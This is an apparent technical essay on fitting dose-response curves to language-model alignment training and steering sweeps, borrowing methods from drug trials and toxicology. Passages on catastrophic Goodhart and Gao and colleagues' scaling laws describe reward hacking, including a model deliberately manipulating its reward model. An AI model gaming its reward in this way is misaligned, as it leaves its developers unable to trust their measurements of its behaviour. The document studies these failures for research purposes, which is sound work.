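Setting the autonomy vector to a strength of 2 cut questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. A strength of 3 had about the same effect, but above 5 the model made no tool calls in any task, including questions to the user. A developer who counted only those questions would have mistaken this failure for complete autonomy.

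The phase transition is less certain. At a strength of 2, the model made no tool call on 29 tasks (58%), compared with 19 without steering. A difference of that size could easily appear by chance somewhere among 35 steered conditions. The increase at a strength of 3 is much clearer. The model made 4.26 calls per task, compared with 1.34 without steering, and 88% of the calls at that strength were web searches. But with only three strengths tested, this increase could equally be the steep part of an ordinary S-shaped curve.

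Yap could not predict the type of curve from the vector's length or from how accurately it identified the trait in the model's activations. The vectors for risk calibration and eagerness to use tools were almost equally accurate, but only the tool-use vector redirected the model's behaviour. Timing also mattered, since steering towards autonomy worked when Yap applied it only while the model read the prompt but had no detectable effect when applied only while the model wrote its response. A record of the dose should include where and when the vector was added, as well as its strength.

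### Do these curves predict training?

Decoding-time realignment is the best-supported method for predicting what a different training run would produce, because Liu and colleagues compared it directly with retrained models. It is most reliable for doses weaker than the one used in training. Its formula assumes that training reached the optimum for the β used. Many runs stop well before that, probably including those in the safety sweep by Shen and colleagues, and for such runs realignment will exaggerate the effect of a smaller β.

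Weight extrapolation is a poor predictor of what longer training does. Training on all of the data gave a lower win rate than extrapolating from the model trained on 20% of it. Further training did not keep moving the weights in the same direction, because the model learned other things, probably including to write longer answers. This result favours ExPO, but it means that the best α is a poor guide to the best number of training steps.

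Wolf and colleagues show that one step of a simple form of preference training shifts a model's activations in the same way as steering, with the learning rate as the strength. This equivalence assumes that training adjusts the activations directly, but it actually adjusts weights that all prompts share. The equivalence also covers only a single step. Over many steps, the direction can change at each training step and damage to other abilities can be corrected, while steering only moves the activations further in the original direction. Wolf and colleagues therefore expect fine-tuning to preserve helpfulness better than steering.

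The results for refusals show the same limitation. Every refusal vector raised refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, whereas López-Ávila and colleagues cut false refusals with little loss of safety by adding matched harmless examples to the training data. A steering curve can show a developer how a stricter or more lenient version of the current model would behave, but not how much better the model could become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

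## Fitting the curve and predicting beyond tested doses

Most of the curves described so far have between three and seven points. To estimate the response at any other dose, a developer has to assume something about the shape of the curve. Drug trials have the same problem. A mid-stage trial usually tests only three to seven active doses, according to *Model Selection versus Model Averaging in Dose Finding Studies* (2015). Biostatisticians have developed methods for fitting curves to so few doses, and much of this work also applies to training sweeps.

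### The standard curves

In the table, $x$ is the dose and $E_0$ is the response at dose zero.

| Curve | Response at dose $x$ | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $E_0+cx$ | $c$ is the change per unit of dose |
| Emax | $E_0+E_{\max}\dfrac{x}{x+D_{50}}$ | $E_{\max}$ is the largest possible change, and $D_{50}$ is the dose that produces half of it |
| Hill | $E_0+E_{\max}\dfrac{x^h}{x^h+D_{50}^h}$ | $h$ sets the steepness, and $h=1$ gives the Emax curve |
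| Logistic | $\log\dfrac{p}{1-p}=\ell_0+cx$ | $p$ is a rate, $\ell_0$ its log-odds at dose zero and $c$ the change in log-odds per unit of dose |
| Quadratic | $E_0+c_1x+c_2x^2$ | If $c_2$ is negative, the peak is at $x=-c_1/(2c_2)$ |
| Threshold | $E_0+c\,\max(0,\,x-\tau)$ | τ is the dose at which the response starts to change |

The Emax curve rises fastest at the start and then saturates. It fits Shen and colleagues' safety sweep much better than the straight line in 1/β that the theory predicted. With a maximum gain of 4 in log-odds and a $D_{50}$ of 200 on the 1/β scale, the curve comes within 0.4 of all four measured gains.

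In a Hill curve, going from 10% to 90% of the maximum effect requires an $81^{1/h}$-fold increase in dose. That is 81-fold for $h=1$ but only threefold for $h=4$, so a steep Hill curve is hard to distinguish from a threshold unless several doses fall within the rise. The Hill curve has four parameters, so fitting it requires at least four doses, including zero. With exactly four, no data are left to check the fit.

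The quadratic is the only curve in the table that can change direction, which makes it useful for fitting helpfulness and reward. But it soon predicts impossible values, such as negative win rates, outside the tested range.

### Designing the sweep

A sweep needs a zero dose as a baseline for the other doses. In alignment training, this is the reference model, tested with the same prompts and judge as the rest. In a β sweep, the reference model corresponds to an infinite β, so 1/β is a more convenient scale. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology for model-based design* (2014) allows any continuous measure to serve as the dose if its values can be ordered and the differences between them are meaningful. The opinion does not cover curves plotted against measured exposure, which is the counterpart of the realised shift in alignment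 training.

A rule of thumb in the same opinion is to test four to seven active doses over a more than tenfold range. The placement of the doses matters as much as their number. In *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, the European Food Safety Authority's manual for toxicity data, More, Bampidis and colleagues (2022) look for at least three clearly different levels of response. If only the zero dose differs from the others, the whole rise happened between zero and the smallest dose tested. This may have happened in *Refuse without Refusal*. When the responses contained both an apology and an explanation, over-refusal was already high with the smallest safety set and barely changed with larger ones. If the untrained model refused much less, a developer would need to test sets of 10 or 50 examples to see the curve.

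The developer must also decide how many models to train at each dose. A refusal rate of 10% measured on 250 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/250}$, or about 1.9 percentage points. This covers the luck of the test but not the luck of training. Two runs with different random seeds can differ at the same dose, by as much as eight points in the experiments of López-Ávila and colleagues. Let τ now be the standard deviation between training runs, $R$ the number of runs and $N$ the number of prompts per run. If each run gets its own sample of prompts, the standard error of the average rate is roughly

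$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\left(\tau^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\right)}$$

The table assumes that τ is three points and the refusal rate is 10%.

| Training runs | Prompts per run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 250 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 250 | 1.6 |

Testing one model on 40 times as many prompts barely reduces the error, while adding two more training runs nearly halves it. Responses from the same trained model resemble one another, as do pups from the same litter in toxicology experiments on pregnant animals. According to More and colleagues, treating the pups as independent makes standard errors too small, and the same applies to the responses. With these numbers, testing a single run on any number of prompts gives no more precision than about 100 prompts spread over 100 separate runs.

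Testing on more prompts helps if the question is about one finished model. A developer releasing the exact model that was tested needs to know its refusal rate, which other runs don't affect. The same applies to a curve for steering or weight extrapolation, where every point comes from the same trained model. Repeated training runs matter for claims about the dose itself, such as whether six epochs cause more over-refusal than three, or what the next run will do.

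Saving several versions of a model during one training run takes little extra compute, but the same random variation can affect all of them. If the run happens to produce a cautious model, every point on the curve may be too high. The developer can still use these versions if the analysis accounts for the correlations between points, but estimating those correlations takes several complete runs.

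### Testing for a trend and choosing a curve

Fitting several curves to the data and keeping the best one leads to overfitting and overconfident estimates, as Bornkamp, Bretz and Pinheiro (2013) warn in *Efficient statistical methodology for model-based design and analysis*. MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure and modelling) avoids part of this problem by fixing the candidate curve shapes before the experiment. The original version assumed normally distributed responses with equal variances. Pinheiro, Bornkamp and colleagues (2013) extended it to yes-or-no outcomes, such as refusals, and to correlated measurements in *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models*.

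Suppose a developer plans to train for 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 epochs, with three runs per dose and 250 prompts per run. The candidate curves are a straight line, an Emax curve with $D_{50}=1$ and a Hill curve with $D_{50}=5$ and $h=3$. The developer has guessed these values of $D_{50}$ and $h$, but does not have to guess $E_0$ or $E_{\max}$ because only the shape of each curve matters at this stage.

Each shape defines a set of weights for a trend test. When all doses have the same standard error, the most powerful weights are the curve's heights at the tested doses minus their average, scaled so that their squares sum to one. The test statistic $z$ is the weighted sum of the responses divided by that sum's standard error. The table shows this test applied to invented over-refusal rates, each with a standard error of two points.

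| | 0 epochs | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 10% | 10% | 11% | 15% | 17% | |
| Linear weights | −0.46 | −0.35 | −0.15 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 3.1 |
| Emax weights | −0.81 | −0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Hill weights | −0.42 | −0.41 | −0.21 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 3.2 |

A single one-sided test at the 5% level would require $z$ to exceed 1.64. Running three tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so the threshold must be higher. It would be 2.1 if the tests were independent, but their weights are similar, so about 1.9 is enough. It should be slightly higher still if the developer estimates the standard error from only a few runs. All three candidates pass, so there is good evidence of a trend. Comparing only the 12-epoch and zero-epoch doses would have given a $z$ of 2.5, because that comparison ignores the doses in between.

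The developer then refits the curves that passed the trend test, this time estimating all their parameters. Estimating them before the test would produce many more false alarms, because the shapes would already have been adjusted to the data. One way to compare the refitted curves is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which here is the sum of squared errors, with each error measured in standard errors, plus two for each parameter. Lower is better, and the line scores 4.7, the Emax curve 6.6 and the Hill curve 8.0. The Hill curve had the highest $z$ and passes almost exactly through the data, but its four parameters add 8 to its score.

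The developer can pick the line or average all three curves with weights proportional to $\exp(-\mathrm{AIC}/2)$, which are 63%, 25% and 12%. Averaging is usually safer when the AIC scores are this close, because a slightly different set of runs could have changed the ranking. The choice of curve can matter a lot. In an example by Bornkamp and colleagues, the smallest dose with a worthwhile effect ranges from 50 to 350 depending on which of several plausible curves is true.

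Another limit of MCP-Mod is that its test can lose much of its power if the true curve is unlike all of the candidates, as *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) notes. This matters for helpfulness, which often rises and then falls. If the rise and fall are symmetrical around the middle of the tested range, the weights for a straight line give a $z$ of about zero, however large the effect. At least one candidate therefore needs a peak. Each added candidate raises the $z$ that all the others must reach to be significant, and the usual advice is to have three to seven.

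The European Medicines Agency also reviewed simulations that compared MCP-Mod with the common practice of testing dose groups in pairs. The pairwise designs did well for some true curves and badly for others, while MCP-Mod was more consistent. Picking the dose with the most impressive pairwise result also exaggerated that dose's effect, because some of that result was luck. The same kind of luck may partly explain why some learning-rate schedules at first seemed to reduce emergent misalignment in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

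### Two curves that agree on every tested dose

A good fit says little about untested doses further out. Consider two reward curves, plotted against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, with the forms that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning and best-of-n:

$$R_1=d\,(1-0.3\ln d),\qquad R_2=d\,(1.165-0.165\,d)$$

| $d$ | KL (nats) | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.58 | 1.67 |
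| 3 | 9 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.34 | 2.02 |
| 6 | 36 | 2.77 | 1.05 |

A developer who tested only the first three doses would need very precise measurements to tell these curves apart. They differ there by at most 0.09, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses. But at $d=6$, the first curve predicts a further improvement, while the second predicts that about half of the gain is gone. The first curve peaks at $d=10.3$ (106 nats) and the second at $d=3.5$ (12 nats).

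Averaging the two curves does not solve this, because the equal-weight prediction at $d=6$ is 1.91, far from both. It would be more honest to report the whole range, from 1.05 to 2.77. One extra measurement at $d=4$, where the curves differ by 0.32, would help more than any statistical refinement.

Gao and colleagues successfully predicted results beyond their data. They committed to the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula still fit. This was a real test, but the extrapolation was smaller than the 60-fold increase in samples suggests. KL divergence grew only from 5.9 to 10 nats, so $d$ increased by 30%. In the example above, increasing $d$ by 30% from 3 gives 3.9, where the two curves still differ by only 0.27.

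Gao and colleagues' other extrapolations are weaker evidence. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to small divergences and predicted larger ones, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula. They rejected one alternative, $d\,(a-b\log(1+d))$, which has a sensible finite slope at zero but extrapolated much worse. The same formulas also consistently underestimated the proxy reward at larger divergences. Gao and colleagues advise caution because a model that can deliberately manipulate its reward model could break the pattern.

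### The benchmark dose

Developers often need to know how much training they can apply before a side effect becomes noticeable, and they can estimate this without extrapolation. Toxicologists used to answer a similar question about chemicals with the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose without a statistically significant harmful effect. The European guidance recommends the benchmark dose over the NOAEL. The benchmark dose is the dose at which a fitted curve reaches a small change in response that the researcher chose in advance.

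*Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the guidance, gives a simple example. The fitted response at dose zero is 8.7, and the chosen change is a 5% increase, to 9.14. The curve reaches 9.14 at a dose of 21.5, which is the benchmark dose. Because the curve is uncertain, regulators normally use the lower confidence bound on the benchmark dose, which is 18 here. Below a dose of 18, the change is probably smaller than 5%.

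The main problem with the NOAEL is that a harmful dose can be classed as harmless because the test failed to detect the harm. On a 34-prompt over-refusal probe like the one used for *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, an increase from 2 refusals to 7 (6% to 21%) is not statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, so a developer who relied on significance would call the larger dose harmless. More and colleagues report that for yes-or-no outcomes in toxicology, the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10%.

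The epoch sweep shows the difference between the two methods. The fitted line rises by 0.64 points per epoch, so if the developer wants to limit the rise in over-refusal to five percentage points, the benchmark dose is 5/0.64, or 7.8 epochs. The slope has a standard error of 0.21, which puts the upper end of its 90% confidence interval at 0.98 and the lower bound on the benchmark dose at 5.1 epochs. The next table repeats the calculation for the same average rates with only one run per dose.

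| | NOAEL | Benchmark dose | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs per dose | 6 epochs | 7.8 epochs | 5.1 epochs |
| One run per dose | 12 epochs | 7.8 epochs | 4.0 epochs |

Using one run per dose instead of three doubles the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) from six epochs to 12, but reduces the lower bound on the benchmark dose. The NOAEL rises because, with one run, even the seven-point rise at 12 epochs, the largest dose in the sweep, is not significant. This makes the NOAEL a poor safety rule, since it allows more training after a worse experiment. It is too lenient even with three runs, because the measured rise at six epochs was already five points.

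The lower bound of 5.1 epochs assumes that the line is the right curve, but it should also allow for a bend. The benchmark dose is 6.8 epochs on the refitted Emax curve and about 6.1 on the Hill curve, and the weighted average across these two curves and the line is 7.3. At three epochs, over-refusal was only one point above its starting level, but the standard error of this difference is 2.8 points, so that measurement alone cannot rule out a five-point rise.

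### Averaging over curves with Bayesian methods

The 2022 guidance recommends Bayesian model averaging, which combines both kinds of uncertainty in one interval. Each candidate curve starts with a prior probability, usually the same for all, and each of its parameters has a prior distribution. The data then raise the probability of the curves that predicted them well. Each curve also gives a probability distribution for the benchmark dose, and the final distribution is the average of these, weighted by the curves' probabilities. Its 5th percentile is the lower bound and its 95th is the upper bound.

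In *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination*, Aerts, Kremer and colleagues (2026) describe and test the software behind this recommendation. They rewrite each curve so that the benchmark dose is one of its parameters, alongside the responses at zero and at very large doses. This makes prior knowledge easier to state, because people can form an opinion about a benchmark dose much more easily than about an exponent. If the response is still changing quickly at the highest tested doses, the software assumes it will keep changing well beyond the last measurement. Otherwise, it assumes the curve has nearly levelled off.

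The researchers simulated 1,000 experiments based on a study of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and analysed the 647 that showed a dose effect. They counted an estimate as precise enough if its upper bound was less than 50 times its lower bound. The Bayesian software met this standard in 83% of cases, compared with 3% for Proast, an older non-Bayesian program.

Most of this gap probably comes from one setting in Proast rather than the difference between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics. Proast required the response to fall by at least 23% at very large doses, but it fell by about 9% in the bisphenol A data. When Aerts and colleagues removed the requirement and reanalysed the original data, Proast's upper bound was 15 times the lower one, compared with 23 times for the Bayesian software. Their intervals were also slightly overconfident. In the simulations, the lower bound was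 below the true benchmark dose 90% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

The software did worse when the response rose very steeply from zero and the true benchmark dose was about a tenth of the smallest dose tested. Its lower bound on that dose was too high in 23% of these simulations, and Proast did no better. Over-refusal may rise this steeply when a few hundred stock refusals are enough to change a model's behaviour, so small doses deserve more attention than a developer might give them.

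The Bayesian approach may be most useful when there are few runs. In a real study with eight animals per dose, Proast's upper bound was almost 30,000 times its lower bound, while the Bayesian upper bound was only 8 times its lower bound. A developer could also use earlier sweeps on similar models to set the prior for the benchmark dose. More and colleagues caution that a misplaced prior biases the estimate. A change in training data or refusal wording could easily make a prior based on earlier sweeps wrong for the new model.

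Some of the assumptions need changing for language models. For yes-or-no outcomes, the software's curves approach 100% as the dose increases, but over-refusal can level off far lower, as it did at around 65% in *Refuse without Refusal*. All of the software's curves also move in only one direction, and none could describe a sweep in which over-refusal falls with more epochs, as it did in one comparison by López-Ávila and colleagues. The standard of 50 for the ratio between the bounds is also too loose. It may be acceptable for chemicals tested over a 10,000-fold range of doses, but an interval from half an epoch to 25 epochs would be useless to a developer.

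The guidance usually defines the change for yes-or-no outcomes as extra risk, which is the increase divided by the share not affected at dose zero. If over-refusal starts at 10%, a rise of five percentage points is an extra risk of 5/90, or 5.6%. Percentage points are simpler for a developer, since a five-point rise means five more refusals per 100 harmless prompts of the tested kind, whatever the starting rate. In either case, the developer should choose the size of the change before looking at the results. More and colleagues advise against increasing it later to get a more convenient answer.

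### Failures too rare to appear on the curve

All of these methods fit averages, and an average can look fine while a few responses are extremely bad. Kwa and colleagues show how large this problem could become in theory when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, for any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some model stays within the limit and has an average proxy reward above the target. If true quality is light-tailed, this model is hardly better than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

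The proof relies on slightly raising the probability of rare, high-reward responses. Suppose the trained model has probability $10/t$ of giving a response with proxy reward above $t$, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. These responses contribute at least 10 points to the average proxy reward. If the reference model gives them with probability $q$, the KL divergence is approximately $(10/t)\log\big((10/t)/q\big)$. The table compares a heavy tail, $q=1/t^2$, with a light one, $q=e^{-t}$.

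| Proxy reward $t$ | How often the trained model exceeds it | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the same gain always requires a shift of about 10 nats, but with the heavy tail, the required shift shrinks towards zero as the responses become rarer and more extreme. In the last row, the realised shift is tiny and 99,999 responses in 100,000 are as good as before. The theorem holds even if the remaining response is useless or harmful.

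A smooth curve over the tested doses can't rule out rare failures, and neither can a small KL divergence. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 responses, a test with 250 responses will miss it 78% of the time. Repeating the test at ten doses would produce a smooth, flat curve whether the behaviour were absent or equally rare at each dose, and fitting a better curve to the same data would not help detect it.

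The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They then used an automated search to find token sequences that Starling rated highly. A model that produced the highest-rated sequence 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the reference model and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, which is very little for that distance.

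This is reassuring about the theorem's mechanism, but only for two small, old reward models. Kwa and colleagues point out that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. Even with light-tailed errors, their guarantee depends on the doubtful independence assumption mentioned earlier. A reward with a fixed maximum rules out unlimited proxy reward, but it can still be wrong about a rare and harmful response.

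## Dose-finding designs from clinical trials

The methods in the previous section are for analysing a sweep whose doses the developer chose in advance. Early cancer trials can't work that way, because some of those doses might kill patients. Doctors start with a low dose and use the results from each small group of patients to choose the next one. Developers could use the same rules, treating over-refusal as the side effect and the drop in harmful compliance as the benefit.

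### The maximum tolerated dose

A phase I trial is usually the first test of a drug in people. In cancer, its main aim is to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). The doctors first list the side effects that count as a dose-limiting toxicity, meaning one too serious to accept. They then choose a target rate θ, and the MTD is the dose at which that share of patients would have such a side effect:

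$$P(\text{toxicity}\mid\text{dose}=\mathrm{MTD})=\theta$$

O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, give 0.2, 0.25 and 0.33 as common values of θ. They assume that each patient has a threshold and tolerates every dose below it and none above. The toxicity curve then shows the share of patients whose threshold is below each dose. Prompts can behave the same way, as in the steering experiments where each request switched from one behaviour to the other at its own strength.

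For over-refusal, θ would be the tolerance limit, the highest rate that the developer accepts. The MTD is the highest dose that stays within this limit, whereas the benchmark dose is the dose that produces a small change from the starting level.

### The 3+3 rule

The simplest way to look for the MTD needs no statistics:

1. Give three patients the lowest dose.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, give three new patients the next dose up.
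3. If exactly one does, give three more patients the same dose. Move up only if none of these three has a toxicity.
4. If two or more patients at one dose have a toxicity, stop. The next lower dose is the MTD.

Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace the rule to a course held in Brussels in 1972 and cite a review in which 96.7% of phase I cancer trials from 2007 and 2008 used it. They recommend against it. One toxicity in three patients is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.8% to 90.6%, and the rule does not use data from other doses or have a target toxicity rate.

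We can calculate how often it goes wrong. If the true toxicity rate at a dose is $p$, the trial moves past that dose with probability

$$(1-p)^3+3p(1-p)^2\,(1-p)^3$$

The 3+3 rule has a 71% chance of escalating past a dose with a true toxicity rate of 20%, and still a 17% chance when the true rate is 50%. If five doses have true rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50%, the rule picks the 20% dose in 38% of trials and one of the two more toxic doses in 25%.

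### The continual reassessment method

The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses all the results so far to choose each dose:

1. Choose the target θ and guess the toxicity rate at each dose. These guesses are called the skeleton.
2. Treat one patient or a small group at the starting dose.
3. Fit a one-parameter curve to all the results so far.
4. Give the next group the dose whose estimated rate is closest to θ, and return to step 3.
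5. When the planned number of patients is reached, the dose that the next patient would have received is the MTD.

A common choice for the curve is the power model, in which every prior guess gets the same exponent $c$:

$$\text{rate at dose } i=(\text{prior rate at dose } i)^{\,c}$$

With $c=1$ the guesses stay as they are. A smaller $c$ raises all of them and a larger one lowers them.

Suppose a developer has five strengths of safety training, expects over-refusal rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50%, and accepts at most about 20%. *A phase I study of docetaxel plus synthetic lycopene* used similar numbers, with a target of 0.20 and two skeletons, one of which was 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The developer trains a model at dose 3, the best guess for the MTD, and it refuses 30 of 100 harmless prompts. With data from only one dose, the best-fitting exponent makes the dose-response model match the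 observed rate exactly. Solving $0.20^c=0.30$ gives $c=\ln 0.30/\ln 0.20$, or about 0.75.

| Dose | Prior rate | Revised rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | about 1% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | about 30% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | about 99% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.46 | over 99% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | over 99% |

The revised rate closest to 20% is 18%, so the next run uses dose 2. If this run gives 12 refusals out of 100, refitting to both results gives an exponent of about 0.83 and estimates of 15% at dose 2 and 26% at dose 3, so the method stays at dose 2. With only one parameter, the curve can't match both measurements (12% and 30%). O'Quigley and Conaway accept this because the curve only has to be accurate near the MTD. A developer, however, could train a model at a strength between the two doses, which is harder to do with tablets.

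The original method starts at the best guess. Many trials now start lower, and some forbid skipping an untested dose on the way up. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) explains these changes and mentions a stricter version of step 4, which picks the dose closest to the target without exceeding it.

The CRM performs better than the 3+3 rule in most comparisons. Jaki and colleagues cite a review in which Bayesian adaptive designs, the family to which the CRM belongs, treated 55% of patients at the best dose, compared with 35% for the 3+3 rule. Refitting also makes it easy to correct mistakes. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes a trial in which doctors later decided that the first recorded toxicity had not been dose-limiting. They refitted the curve with the corrected label, and the trial ended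 with a higher MTD than it would have otherwise. A developer who finds that a judge has mislabelled some refusals could also correct the labels and refit the curve.

### Escalation with overdose control

The CRM uses only the best estimate for each dose. If the target is 0.30, it treats doses with estimated rates of 0.2 and 0.4 as equally good, though most doctors would not. Mozgunov and Jaki (2018) point out this equal treatment in *Improving Safety of the Continual Reassessment Method via a Modified Allocation Rule*.

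Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) changes the rule for choosing the next dose. After each result, it calculates a probability distribution for the MTD. The next dose is the highest one whose probability of exceeding the MTD is no more than a set limit $q$, often 25%. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, show that this is equivalent to counting an overdose $(1-q)/q$ times as heavily as an underdose of the same size, or three times as heavily when the limit is 25%.

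The last column of the table shows the result for the over-refusal example. Dose 2 has about a 30% chance of exceeding the 20% target, which is above the limit, so EWOC picks dose 1. This calculation uses a weak prior and treats the 100 answers as independent. If the developer had tested 400 prompts at dose 3 and again found 30% refusals, dose 2 would have had only about a 15% chance of exceeding the target, and EWOC would have picked it.

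A 25% limit can be too cautious late in a trial. *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017) describes versions that start at 25% and gradually raise the limit to 50%, in one version only after a patient has no toxicity. The estimate of the MTD can still be imprecise. In a trial described by Tighiouart and Rogatko, with doses between 60 and 600 mg/m², the next dose after 33 patients would have been 328 mg/m², but the 95% interval for the MTD ran from 160.5 to 536.1.

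Tighiouart and Rogatko report simulations in which EWOC gave excessive doses to fewer patients than the CRM did, but was slower to settle on the right dose when its limit was fixed. Mozgunov and Jaki add that EWOC underestimates the MTD in many realistic scenarios.

### Why cancer trials moved away from the maximum tolerated dose

All three designs assume that the highest tolerable dose is the right target. This made sense for older chemotherapy. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's final guidance on cancer drug doses, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), chemotherapy had steep dose-response curves and was not very specific to its target, and patients accepted severe side effects because they had no effective alternative.

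Most newer cancer drugs act on a particular molecular pathway. Their benefit often levels off below the MTD, so a higher dose mostly adds side effects. Some trials never reach an MTD, and companies have then carried the highest tested dose into later trials. Patients may also take these drugs for years, so mild but persistent side effects matter more, and a phase I trial that counts only severe ones in the first few weeks will miss them. The FDA set up *Project Optimus* to change this way of choosing doses.

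The guidance recommends comparing several doses before approval, preferably by randomly assigning patients to them. The comparison should cover both benefit and harm, including milder side effects, but it need not be large enough to prove one dose is better. *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*, Shah's presentation on the guidance, gives the example of a lung cancer trial that compared two doses of trastuzumab deruxtecan.

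| | 5.4 mg/kg | 6.4 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour response | 58% | 43% |
| Interstitial lung disease or pneumonitis | 6% | 14% |
| Stopped taking the drug | 8% | 16% |

The response comparison included only 80 patients, so the higher response at the lower dose may be due to chance. But nothing in these results favours the higher dose. Shah also reports that greater exposure to the drug was associated with more lung disease but had no clinically significant relationship with tumour response.

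Training a model until harmful compliance stops falling repeats the old mistake. On a saturating curve, the last few doses add almost no safety, while over-refusal may still be rising, as it was with the bare refusals in *Refuse without Refusal*. A developer who measures only harmful compliance has no reason to prefer a smaller dose. Training also has mild side effects, such as a needless warning before a correct answer. A judge that counts only outright refusals would miss these, but users would see them every day.

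O'Quigley and Conaway describe an extension of the CRM for finding the "most successful dose", at which the largest share of patients benefit without a toxicity. This method doesn't apply directly to language models, because one patient can have both outcomes, whereas a model's safety is measured on harmful prompts and its over-refusal on harmless ones. Developers therefore have to decide how much weight to give each.

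### Do the premises hold for language models?

The argument for using these designs in alignment training depends on five premises:

- The doses have a known order.
- Toxicity rises with dose.
- The units of the trial are comparable with one another.
- Harm shows up during the trial.
- Each observation is costly.

If all five held, a developer would have the same reasons as a doctor to start low and let each result determine the next dose.

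The order of doses is clear when only one setting changes, such as the number of epochs, but less clear when two change together. Six epochs with 5% safety data may be a larger or smaller dose than three epochs with 10%. Trials of drug combinations have the same difficulty. Chen and Mozgunov (2024), in *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions*, count 42 possible orderings for two drugs at three doses each. A version of the CRM that considers several orderings can fail if the trial's designer picks the wrong ones. In one simulated scenario, with six commonly recommended orderings, it found the right combination 15% of the time, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 26%. More patients would not have fixed this, since the success rate did not approach 100% even in very large samples.

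Over-refusal often rises with dose, as Lu and colleagues found, but in one of López-Ávila and colleagues' comparisons it fell from 25% after four epochs to 13% after twelve, though variation between runs may exaggerate the fall. The CRM, EWOC and the 3+3 rule all assume that harm rises with dose. A developer who started at four epochs with a tolerance limit of 15% and followed any of these designs would have reduced training, and so would never have tested twelve epochs or found that over-refusal fell.

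The third premise causes the most trouble in the calculations because prompts given to one model, unlike patients, are not separate tests of the dose. The EWOC calculation above ignored this. If the standard deviation between runs is three percentage points, as in the previous section's example, then after 400 prompts on one run the probability that dose 2 exceeds the target is about 26% instead of 15%, so EWOC goes back to dose 1.

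Harmless prompts also differ, as patients do. Tighiouart and Rogatko point out that using a single MTD means assuming every group of patients tolerates the drug equally well. In one of their trials, ignoring an important predictor of toxicity would have given many patients severe side effects and many others too low a dose. Similarly, a model with 15% over-refusal on average may refuse half of all harmless questions about medicines. A tolerable dose doesn't transfer between models either. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) steered two Qwen coding models towards particular programming languages and looked for the largest strength that never affected control prompts. For Rust, it was 8 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0 in the 14-billion-parameter model. For C#, it was 0 in the smaller model and 2 in the larger one.

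Language models suit these designs better than patients do in that their side effects can be measured sooner. A cancer trial waits three to six weeks for each cycle of treatment, whereas a developer can measure over-refusal within minutes of training. Such quick tests still miss harm that is rare or depends on later events. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns that further training a finished model for an ordinary purpose can remove its safety behaviour, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. A test before release cannot detect this unless the developer also fine-tunes the model and tests it again.

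The analogy is weakest on the question of harm, because an observation in a phase I trial may injure someone. O'Quigley and Conaway explain that ethical rules require each patient to get the dose that seems best for that patient, even if researchers would learn more from another dose. They add that other goals might be defensible in experiments on animals, or on healthy volunteers at little risk. A badly over-trained model injures nobody while it stays in the laboratory, so the developer can choose the most informative dose, even one that is almost certainly too large.

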